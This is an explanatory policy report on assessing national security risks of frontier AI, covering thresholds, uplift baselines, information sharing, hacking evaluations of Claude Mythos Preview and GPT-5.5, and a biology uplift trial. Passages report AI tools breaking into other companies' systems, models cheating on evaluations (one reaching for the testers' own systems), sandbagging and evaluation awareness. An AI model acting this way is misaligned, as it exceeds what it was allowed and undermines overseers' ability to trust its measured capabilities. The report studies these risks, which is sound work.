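# Identifying national security risks in frontier AI models and sharing information about them securely

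## What makes an AI capability a national security matter, and who knows what

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, most prominently Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build them and offer them to the public as chatbots and programming tools. One model can draft a contract, repair a program and explain a laboratory procedure. Governments take an interest in this breadth because the same model can also look for flaws in other people's programs and explain laboratory procedures to anyone, including people who intend harm.

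A capability of concern is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) named three: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets, and escaping human control through deception. AI companies' own lists are similar. The evaluation group METR compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common entries were biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Some companies also list models copying themselves to other servers or manipulating people on a large scale.

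These capabilities already exist. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) wrote in June that advanced models can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks on them and run complex operations with little human input. Autonomous action, where the model does harm that nobody asked for, has also occurred. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed break-ins by their own AI tools into other companies' systems.

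### From a capability to a risk

The danger a model poses depends on what it can do, who would use it, what else they would need, and what defences stand in their way. One such user might be a person without laboratory training who wants to produce a known pathogen.

If a model answers biology questions well and can explain why an experiment failed, standard tests show this quickly. A high score is informative, but only about the quality of the model's advice.

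The value of that advice depends on who receives it. A trained virologist may not need it, and a state weapons programme has its own experts. Novices could gain the most from it, but they also have the most left to learn. Companies therefore specify the user when they define capability levels. Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced, set one level for help to people with "basic technical backgrounds" and another for help to "moderately resourced state programs", as METR records.

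Our novice also needs materials, equipment, money and practical laboratory skill. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum (the industry body of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), calls a missing piece of this kind a bottleneck and gives laboratory skill as its example. If experts believe that novices fail because they cannot carry out the physical work, the test should measure whether the model helps them complete it, which a written exam would not show.

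Defences also matter. Firms that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for, laboratories that run experiments remotely can screen their orders, and health services can stock treatments. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked agencies to work on all three. The company also has its own defences, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests.

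If any one of these conditions fails, the attack fails. The danger can therefore grow while the model stays the same, for instance because equipment gets cheaper or a screening scheme lapses. Mistakes about which condition is the bottleneck also matter. If experts were wrong to think laboratory skill was the main obstacle, a test showing that a model adds little to that skill would give false reassurance. Hacking has fewer such obstacles than a biological attack. The attacker needs only a computer and an unpatched target, so an improvement in the model turns into risk much faster.

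### How companies test, and what they compare the results with

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, rather than what it does for ordinary users with its safeguards on. Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse, such as trained refusals, programs that scan conversations for harmful content, monitoring, and limits on who may use the model. Executive Order 14110 made the same distinction and could count a model as dangerous even if its maker had added safeguards. This is sound because users find ways around safeguards, and anyone who steals the model can remove them.

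The Frontier Model Forum describes three common test designs. The least demanding compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe to release. A bottleneck assessment tests the skill that experts think attackers lack. The most demanding is a simulation, in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a long part of the attack, some with the model and some without. A simulation does not depend on experts identifying the right bottleneck, but it takes time and enough participants to distinguish a real effect from chance.

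All of these can fail through weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, through tools, prompts, repeated attempts and computing budget. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, that it refused the task, or that it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The reliability of a finding of "no dangerous capability" therefore depends on how hard testers tried to find one. The 2024 memorandum required the Department of Energy to test models for nuclear risk both largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after extra training that might strengthen them.

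Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available means. The difficulty is deciding which other means to compare against, because the same experiment can support different figures. For example, if 5 novices in 100 complete a set of laboratory steps with the internet alone, and 20 in 100 do so with a new model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. But if 18 in 100 can already complete the steps with an older model that anyone can download for free, the new model adds only 2 points.

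Companies have chosen different baselines. METR quotes OpenAI's framework, which compares the model with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind's, which compares it with a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines like these show how much AI as a whole has changed the risk. A moving baseline shows what one more release would change. That is arguably a fairer test of a single company, but it lets every company add a little risk without ever crossing a threshold. Official American guidance is still a draft. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

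A threshold is a level of capability at which a company or government has said that stronger safeguards or restrictions apply. Companies set theirs in published safety frameworks. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and eleven companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Typically, a company names an ability, promises to test for it, and commits to particular measures if a model has it. OpenAI, for example, will not release a model that reaches its "High" level until safeguards are in place, and it requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches its "Critical" level. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

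Most of these thresholds rest on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", so someone at the company has to judge whether a test result meets them. The companies can also rewrite them. Anthropic released a third version of its policy in February 2026 and by July had updated it to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). GovAI thought it better on balance for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it would not follow in practice. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot treat a company threshold as fixed. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and explain their thresholds, but lets them decide what the thresholds are.

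### What each side knows

In the example of the novice and the pathogen, the company has only part of the information needed to judge whether the danger is real. It knows how good the model's advice is. It has the model (including versions without safeguards), the internal test results, and the record of what users ask for. It can see a suspicious series of questions about pathogens, but it generally cannot see whether the person asking belongs to a group that has been buying equipment.

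An intelligence agency might know that. Governments also employ people who have worked on real weapons and know which steps defeat amateurs, and they hold classified data that companies cannot lawfully access. The gap is widest in nuclear matters, where the correct answers to a serious test question may themselves be secret. The main thing governments lack is the models. The 2024 memorandum acknowledged that much of the scientific and engineering expertise behind modern AI is "concentrated in the private sector". CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, adds that private companies also hold critical information on what frontier models can do, because the government did not fund or direct the work the way it did with many earlier technologies.

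The memorandum tried to assign tests to the agencies with the relevant expertise. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute was to lead unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomy. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects national security systems, was to develop classified tests for hacking. The Energy Department was to test for nuclear and radiological risks. Agencies that ran tests had 30 days to share their results with the institute, subject to secrecy rules. The memorandum also required that classified biological and chemical tests be impossible to mistake for weapons development.

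A smaller example shows the same division. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, published a chemistry test in October 2026 under a research agreement with the institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale knew how to build the test, and the government chose chemistry and supplied the knowledge of risks.

Companies and government agencies both have reasons to withhold information. CSET expects companies to keep news of advanced capabilities from competitors and to hesitate to report harm that would damage their reputation. Agencies worry that a warning will reveal how they got the information. They may also want to conceal what models can do while they work out a response. CSET grants that some ambiguity could give policymakers time, but warns that too much secrecy would create mistrust abroad and leave everyone outside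 government unable to prepare.

### What could pass between them

Calls for "information sharing" cover very different things, and a leak would do different damage in each case.

| What passes | Usual direction | What the recipient gains | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model, perhaps without safeguards | Company to government | Testers can measure the model's full ability | An intruder can use an unguarded model until the company cuts off access |
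| Model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds | Company to government | The agency can run the model on its own classified computers | A thief keeps the model for good and can retrain it |
| Test results | Both ways | Both sides learn which models come near a threshold | Attackers learn which model to use and where its safeguards are weak; competitors learn how far the company has got |
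| Test questions and answers | Both ways | Both sides measure the same thing | Developers may train models on them and spoil the test; some answers are dangerous in themselves |
| Threat intelligence | Both ways | Each side learns whom and what to look for | The adversary works out the source and changes methods |
| User data | Company to government | Investigators can follow up misuse | Strangers read private conversations, and customers stop trusting the company |

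Model weights are the riskiest information to share because a company cannot recall them once someone has copied them. CSET judged American models vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, which could adapt stolen weights to its own ends, and thought that defenses against such capable attackers might take years to develop. Giving an agency a copy of the weights therefore creates a second place from which someone could steal them. Any central collection of sensitive information carries a similar but smaller risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that pooling model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems would attract attackers.

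Test questions can need protection even when they look harmless, because a test works only while models have not been trained on its questions. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company kept its chemistry data out of circulation for this reason. If a government gives its best questions to every developer, it can compare their models on the same test for a while, but later models may have learned the questions.

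### From a duty to report to voluntary testing

For a little over a year, the United States addressed part of this problem by requiring AI companies to report to the government. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies that were developing powerful models or planned to. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected training from interference, who held the model weights, how those weights were secured, and the results of adversarial tests. Until official testing guidance existed, the results had to cover biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself.

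The order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for a model's ability. Until Commerce set better criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A company can calculate this figure before the model exists, which is impossible with a capability test. However, a more efficient developer could reach the same ability with fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

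This duty required companies to send reports and records. It did not require them to hand over models for testing, or any agency to tell them about threats in return. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. The remaining arrangements were voluntary, including the testing agreements that the AI Safety Institute had already signed with Anthropic and OpenAI. Executive Order 14409, the current order on frontier models, is also voluntary for companies.

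The institutes changed their names in the same period. The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025 and said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or free speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complaining of regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, after a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Leong, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, 2026). Most of its published work so far carries the name CAISI.

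The U.S. AI Safety Institute founded an interagency group on national security testing, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the NSA. The group continued after the institute's first change of name and had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The institute's mission, however, narrowed. In 2024 its tests were also to address privacy, discrimination and free expression where appropriate, and its list of dangers included autonomy. Its current mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, directs it to "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples do not include autonomous action, although two of the companies it works with had reported their own tools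 breaking into other firms' systems that summer.

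## Measuring hacking ability: the 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Testers can measure hacking more directly than any other capability of concern. They can build a practice target, let a model attack it, and have a program check whether the attack worked. The test harms nobody and can include most of what a real attacker would have to do at a keyboard. Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, are unusually well documented.

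Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Because of the model's hacking ability, the company gave it only to selected companies and open-source projects, to use in securing their own software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed later that month. Each company published a system card, a document describing its tests of a new model. UK AISI also tested both models before release.

To break into a system, an attacker usually has to find a software flaw and then build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, treats these two skills separately. A model can be excellent at one and mediocre at the other, and most tests measure only the ability to build exploits.

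### Isolated challenges

The simplest tests use capture-the-flag, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, on a system with a deliberate weakness. A contestant who submits the right text must have got in, so scoring needs no judgement. Cybench, a public test from 2024, consists of 40 such challenges from four competitions.

Anthropic ran 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges, for infrastructure reasons, and Mythos Preview solved every one of them in all ten attempts. A perfect score cannot show how far the model's ability extends beyond the hardest challenge, or whether the next model is better. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about frontier models.

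UK AISI has its own, harder set, with four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert level before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's system card reports a 66.7% success rate for GPT-5.5, with a margin of error of about 16 points, which is far too wide to tell which model is better.

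These challenges leave out much of what real attacks involve. Each tests a narrow set of skills on a prepared target that the contestant knows has a way in, whereas a real attacker may spend weeks on a system that has no usable flaw.

### Flaws in real software

CyberGym tests models on real software instead of prepared puzzles. It collects 1,507 flaws that researchers had already found in open-source projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and has to produce an input that crashes the program. The same input must not crash the repaired version, which is meant to show that the model hit the described flaw and not another one. Mythos Preview scored 83% with one attempt per task. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 67%.

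This test omits the beginning and end of an attack. The model is given a description of the flaw, so it can skip most of the work of finding it, and it only has to crash the program, which is much easier than taking control of a computer. The remaining 17 points may also be a poor measure of ability. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw and suspects that the true share of faulty tasks is higher. If crashes caused by any flaw count, not just the one described, frontier models succeed more than 95% of the time.

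Anthropic therefore tested the second half of the job, turning crashes into working exploits. It took 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser, all since fixed, and asked models to write exploits that could copy a secret file. Each model had five attempts per group, or 250 in all. Mythos Preview succeeded fully in 72.4% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%, according to *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the system card's charts, which works out to 181 successes and 2.

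Mythos Preview far outperformed Opus 4.6, but almost all of its 181 successes used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes it started from. When Anthropic reran the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. Anthropic had also removed the browser's outer layers of protection for the test, so none of these exploits alone could have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

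OpenAI also ran a more realistic internal test called VulnLMP. GPT-5.5 searched for unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, for days at a time under human supervision. It found credible flaws and gained partial control in some cases, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI attributes this mainly to the model's poor judgement about which leads to pursue further. It counted the result as evidence that GPT-5.5 had reached the company's "High" level for hacking but not "Critical".

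### Simulated networks

An attack on a company involves many steps on many machines, and a mistake at any step can end it. A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out such an attack from start to finish. It is a simulated network of computers with weaknesses arranged so that each successful step opens the way to the next. UK AISI has built two. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system and takes seven steps.

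The model starts with an objective and access to the network. Testers count the steps it completes and record whether it reaches the end. They limit each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. UK AISI then received a newer version of the same model and published the results in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

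| UK AISI test | Budget per attempt | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert challenges, average success per attempt | 50 million tokens | 73% | No separate figure | 66.7% |
| The Last Ones, complete runs | 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 in April, 3 of 10 in May |
| Cooling Tower, complete runs | 100 million tokens | None | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

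The May report does not explain why the two figures for GPT-5.5 differ, but chance alone could account for it. If the model's true success rate were 20%, a batch of ten attempts would yield one success or none about 38% of the time, and three or more about 32% of the time. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but they give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds.

The improvement in Mythos Preview matters more for anyone who relies on tests before release. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners received the stronger version on 7 April, while some of the early published tests used a weaker, unfinished one. A government that relied on the first results would have underestimated the model already in use. UK AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change estimates of its ability as much as a new release can. Testers should therefore state the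 exact version they tested, and they need access to the final one.

Both ranges are easier than most real networks because they have no defenders or security software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI therefore limited its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" to which an attacker already has access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of Cooling Tower, so its failure on that range showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

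OpenAI has 15 smaller ranges of its own, a few of which include defences. One of these locks out a model that trips too many defensive measures at once. GPT-5.5 passed it, while the two earlier models in OpenAI's comparison failed. This range is only a modest step towards realism, because no human defender is watching and the lockout is temporary.

### Why a threshold must state its budget

GPT-5.5 passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 ranges (93%), but its first result on The Last Ones was 10%. The scenarios differ in difficulty and scoring. OpenAI gives a model 16 attempts at each scenario and records a pass if at least one succeeds.

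Repeated attempts make a model much more likely to complete a task at least once. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all *n* attempts is 0.9ⁿ, so its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 16 | 81% |
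| 20 | 88% |

The same model will thus usually fail or usually succeed at the task, depending on how many attempts the tester allows. A threshold defined only by whether a model "can complete" an attack is ambiguous because it doesn't specify the number of attempts.

The formula applies to one task with a fixed chance of success, not to an average over many tasks. GPT-5.5 solved UK AISI's expert challenges in two-thirds of single attempts. If it had that same chance on each challenge, it would solve 99.6% of them within five attempts. It actually solved 90.5%, presumably because it fails a few challenges nearly every time and hardly ever fails others. The gap was larger for GPT-5.4, which solved 52.4% in single attempts and 71.4% within five, compared with the 98% given by the formula. Testers should therefore measure success over repeated attempts directly and publish it alongside the single-attempt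 rate.

A similar gap appears in a test by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for AI developers. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of Irregular's 11 long scenarios at least once but succeeded in only 26% of attempts overall.

Whether real attackers can retry as freely as testers do depends on their goal. Someone trying to break into a particular bank may alert its defenders with the first failed attempt. A criminal willing to steal from any company can spread 20 attempts over 20 companies, so the last row of the table is the relevant one for that attacker.

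Models also get further when they can use more tokens in each attempt. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, UK AISI's research paper on its two ranges, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose log-linearly with computing budget, meaning that multiplying the budget by a given factor added a similar amount of progress each time, and the researchers saw no plateau. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap of 100 million tokens, so UK AISI's result is a minimum, and a better-funded attacker could expect to get further.

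In a July 2026 post, UK AISI reported that raising the budget cap changed both models' measured ability and the apparent pace of progress. Irregular found that a success in its long scenarios cost 2.7 times less with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4, so a threshold set in tokens and one set in dollars will diverge over time.

A usable threshold would have to specify the task, the number of attempts, the tokens or money per attempt, the tools, and whether the model's safeguards were on. OpenAI's "Critical" level, as quoted in its system card, requires a model to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". This specifies the kind of attack but not how many attempts the model gets. The classified benchmark for Executive Order 14409 involves the same choice about which conditions to specify.

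### Was Mythos a sudden jump?

Whether hacking ability improved steadily or jumped suddenly affects how often governments need to test models and how much notice they should demand. They can prepare for steady progress by extrapolating from past results, but a sudden jump would mean that the next model might also bring one without warning.

In June 2026 Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee that there had been no jump in capability. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) cites a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair faults in real software, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80%. Mythos Preview scored 93%, which Meserole called only slightly above the projection. In his view, policymakers who were caught off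 guard had not been following the trend.

The forecast was good, but it is weak evidence on this question. It concerned repairing software, a skill related to but distinct from hacking. The earlier models also scored 7 points below the forecast and Mythos Preview 6 points above it, so the two misses nearly cancel out. The share of problems left unsolved fell from about 20% to 7% between one group of models and the next. That drop could be described as a return to the trend or a leap past it, and one forecast is not enough to tell which is right.

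Tests of hacking itself suggest faster progress. UK AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it calculated that this time was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. UK AISI does not know whether their results were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

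These estimates are poorly supported for the longest tasks. The set contains only six tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under the low cap of 2.5 million tokens that UK AISI uses to compare new models with old ones. The results therefore show that it was above the trend, but not by how much.

Epoch AI tried to measure the gap by combining about fifteen hacking tests, most of which concern exploits, into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from harder tests such as ExploitGym, in which models try to exploit 898 real flaws. The two models had looked alike on older tests, where scores were near the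 maximum, and in comparisons that used the early version of Mythos Preview.

Part of the apparent jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring. Between Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 16 to 22, while the share of runs that finished every step rose from zero to three in ten. When reliability at each step improves gradually, the success rate of the whole attack can rise abruptly. A government still has reason to care about the abrupt change, even if the underlying ability grew smoothly, because a victim suffers the whole attack.

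The record of flaws found in real software supports Meserole more, because AI systems were already finding such flaws before Mythos. He pointed out that one found and repaired a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in 2024. Researchers at Berkeley found 15 previously unknown flaws using the models of spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep system had found about 20 by that August.

Against this, Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations, many of which had access to Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase could easily reflect greater spending rather than a jump in ability, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own code. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws, but nobody has tested this.

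Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a code library for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems to a "higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. This is some evidence against a large improvement in finding flaws, although curl may have had few left to find.

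Epoch AI seems right to conclude that there was a large advance in exploiting flaws and an uncertain one in finding them. Meserole's claim that there was no sudden jump holds up reasonably well for finding flaws but poorly for exploiting them. His broader point, that nobody should have been surprised to see models with serious hacking ability by 2026, still holds.

### Later models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and it became the subject of a US export order the same month. It improved only modestly on its predecessor, Mythos Preview. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, it succeeded in 36.7% of attempts at Irregular's long scenarios, against 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for the less specialised Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1, released later that year, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal hacking tests. Hacking ability that had been confined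 to the best models was also spreading to cheaper ones. In July, OpenAI classified all three models in its GPT-5.6 family, including the cheapest, as "High" for hacking, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

SecurityWeek reported that Claude Opus 5, also from July, was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at spotting flaws but well behind at turning them into exploits. A single overall "cyber score" would hide this gap between the two skills. Anthropic presented the gap as deliberate and said it had avoided training the model directly on offensive tasks. If that approach works, companies could offer defenders most of the benefit while withholding part of the danger.

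Models that anyone can download are harder to restrict. In July UK AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A joint assessment with CAISI found that another open model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American models. A lag of this size would give defenders only months to prepare. But UK AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps in hacking ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

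### Cheating and awareness of being tested

A score can also mislead if the model cheats, because a model that gets the answer by a route the testers did not intend gets credit for a skill it may not have. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. In one case, a setup error by UK AISI had made the task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its detection program misses some cases. To catch cheating, a person or another program has to review what the model did as well as its final score, which is laborious.

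A model may also recognise that it is being tested. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that such a model could deliberately underperform on dangerous tasks or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Deliberate underperformance is the main worry for a hacking test.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, looked for this in GPT-5.5. It compared the model's results under ordinary conditions with its results when a high score would have unwelcome consequences. GPT-5.5 did not underperform, and in one test that rewarded scoring below 50%, it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. But in 52% of those samples, the model's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, and it sometimes named the type of test. OpenAI acknowledges that this complicates the result, since recognising the test might be why a model answers honestly.

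Suspicion of this kind has become more common. On Apollo's wider tests, it appeared in 22.1% of samples from GPT-5.5, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex. Anthropic looks for it inside the model as well as in its written output. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. The objection is fair, because readers can't correct the results if they know how often awareness occurs but not what effect it has. The problem also extends beyond one company's models. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)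 reported that several properties that help people oversee AI systems were weakening.

Most of these figures come from tests of how a model behaves, and they do not show that any model has hidden its hacking ability. The published hacking scores are so high that these models seem unlikely to be concealing much. The danger is greater when a model scores just below a threshold, because weak elicitation, an early version of the model, a small testing budget and deliberate underperformance would all produce the same reassuring score.

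## Measuring help with biological and chemical weapons

Hacking tests can reproduce most of an attack, but a model's help with biological and chemical weapons is mostly advice, and a person still has to do the physical work. Testers cannot let anyone do that work with a dangerous agent, so they measure the model's help with something similar and harmless, and then have to argue that the result also applies to weapons.

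Substitutes that involve people are also slow. A laboratory trial takes months to run and more months to analyse, and by then companies have usually replaced the models tested.

### The substitutes

In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy of biosafety evaluations to give companies a shared vocabulary. It sorts tests by method and by subject. The methods are benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), red-team exercises (people try to get harmful help from a model as an attacker would), and controlled studies (people who have the model are compared with people who don't). The subjects are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, knowledge specific to biological weapons, and the model's ability to carry out research steps on its own. The taxonomy divides weapons-specific knowledge by stage of an attack, from the first idea to release. This division is useful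 mainly for exposing gaps, since a company that tests one stage learns little about the others.

Expert-written questions are the cheapest substitute, and a company can run them quickly to compare one model with the next. They are most informative when a model does badly despite serious efforts to draw out its best performance, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be much help, but models now rarely do that badly. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, found that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal anything about new models and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. Evaluators can still use the hard questions to rank models, but not to determine what a novice could do with the answers.

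In a planning task, a model, or a person using one, writes out a procedure, which experts then grade. A good grade means the steps are there and in a sensible order, but it doesn't show whether the person could carry them out.

Trouble-shooting tests resemble laboratory work more closely, because experiments often fail for unclear reasons. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes other designs that OpenAI has tried. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments by seven academics who had not yet shared their results publicly, so it could not have memorised them. In another, from Sequitur Research, the model carries out as much as it can of a simulated laboratory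 project on harmless organisms. These tests reveal more about a model's judgement than an exam does, but a simulation omits physical mistakes such as contaminating a sample.

Only a trial with human participants measures uplift itself. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial that took place entirely on screen. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience did longer computing tasks. Scale AI, which ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers, reported that novices with AI consistently beat a group limited to internet search and, on several benchmarks, trained experts. These results would be alarming if written answers were a good guide to laboratory work.

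### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether LLMs help novices with laboratory biology. It reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The trial was the largest public one of its kind when the paper appeared in February 2026.

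The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The companies' classifiers, programs that sort conversations as harmful or harmless, were off. Everyone had taken a four-hour course in using such models before learning which group they were in.

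Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one common in research. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the goal. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

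| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Chance of a result this favourable to the models if they made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 76% |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 5.9% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 2.5% |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main outcome. It did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner, but researchers checked several outcomes, so this difference may be due to chance.

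Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. But it is consistent with another result. When they split the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them.

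### What the null result does and does not establish

The trial found no significant difference, but it may have been too small to detect one. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because success was rarer than expected, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial would therefore probably have found no significant difference even if the models had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished.

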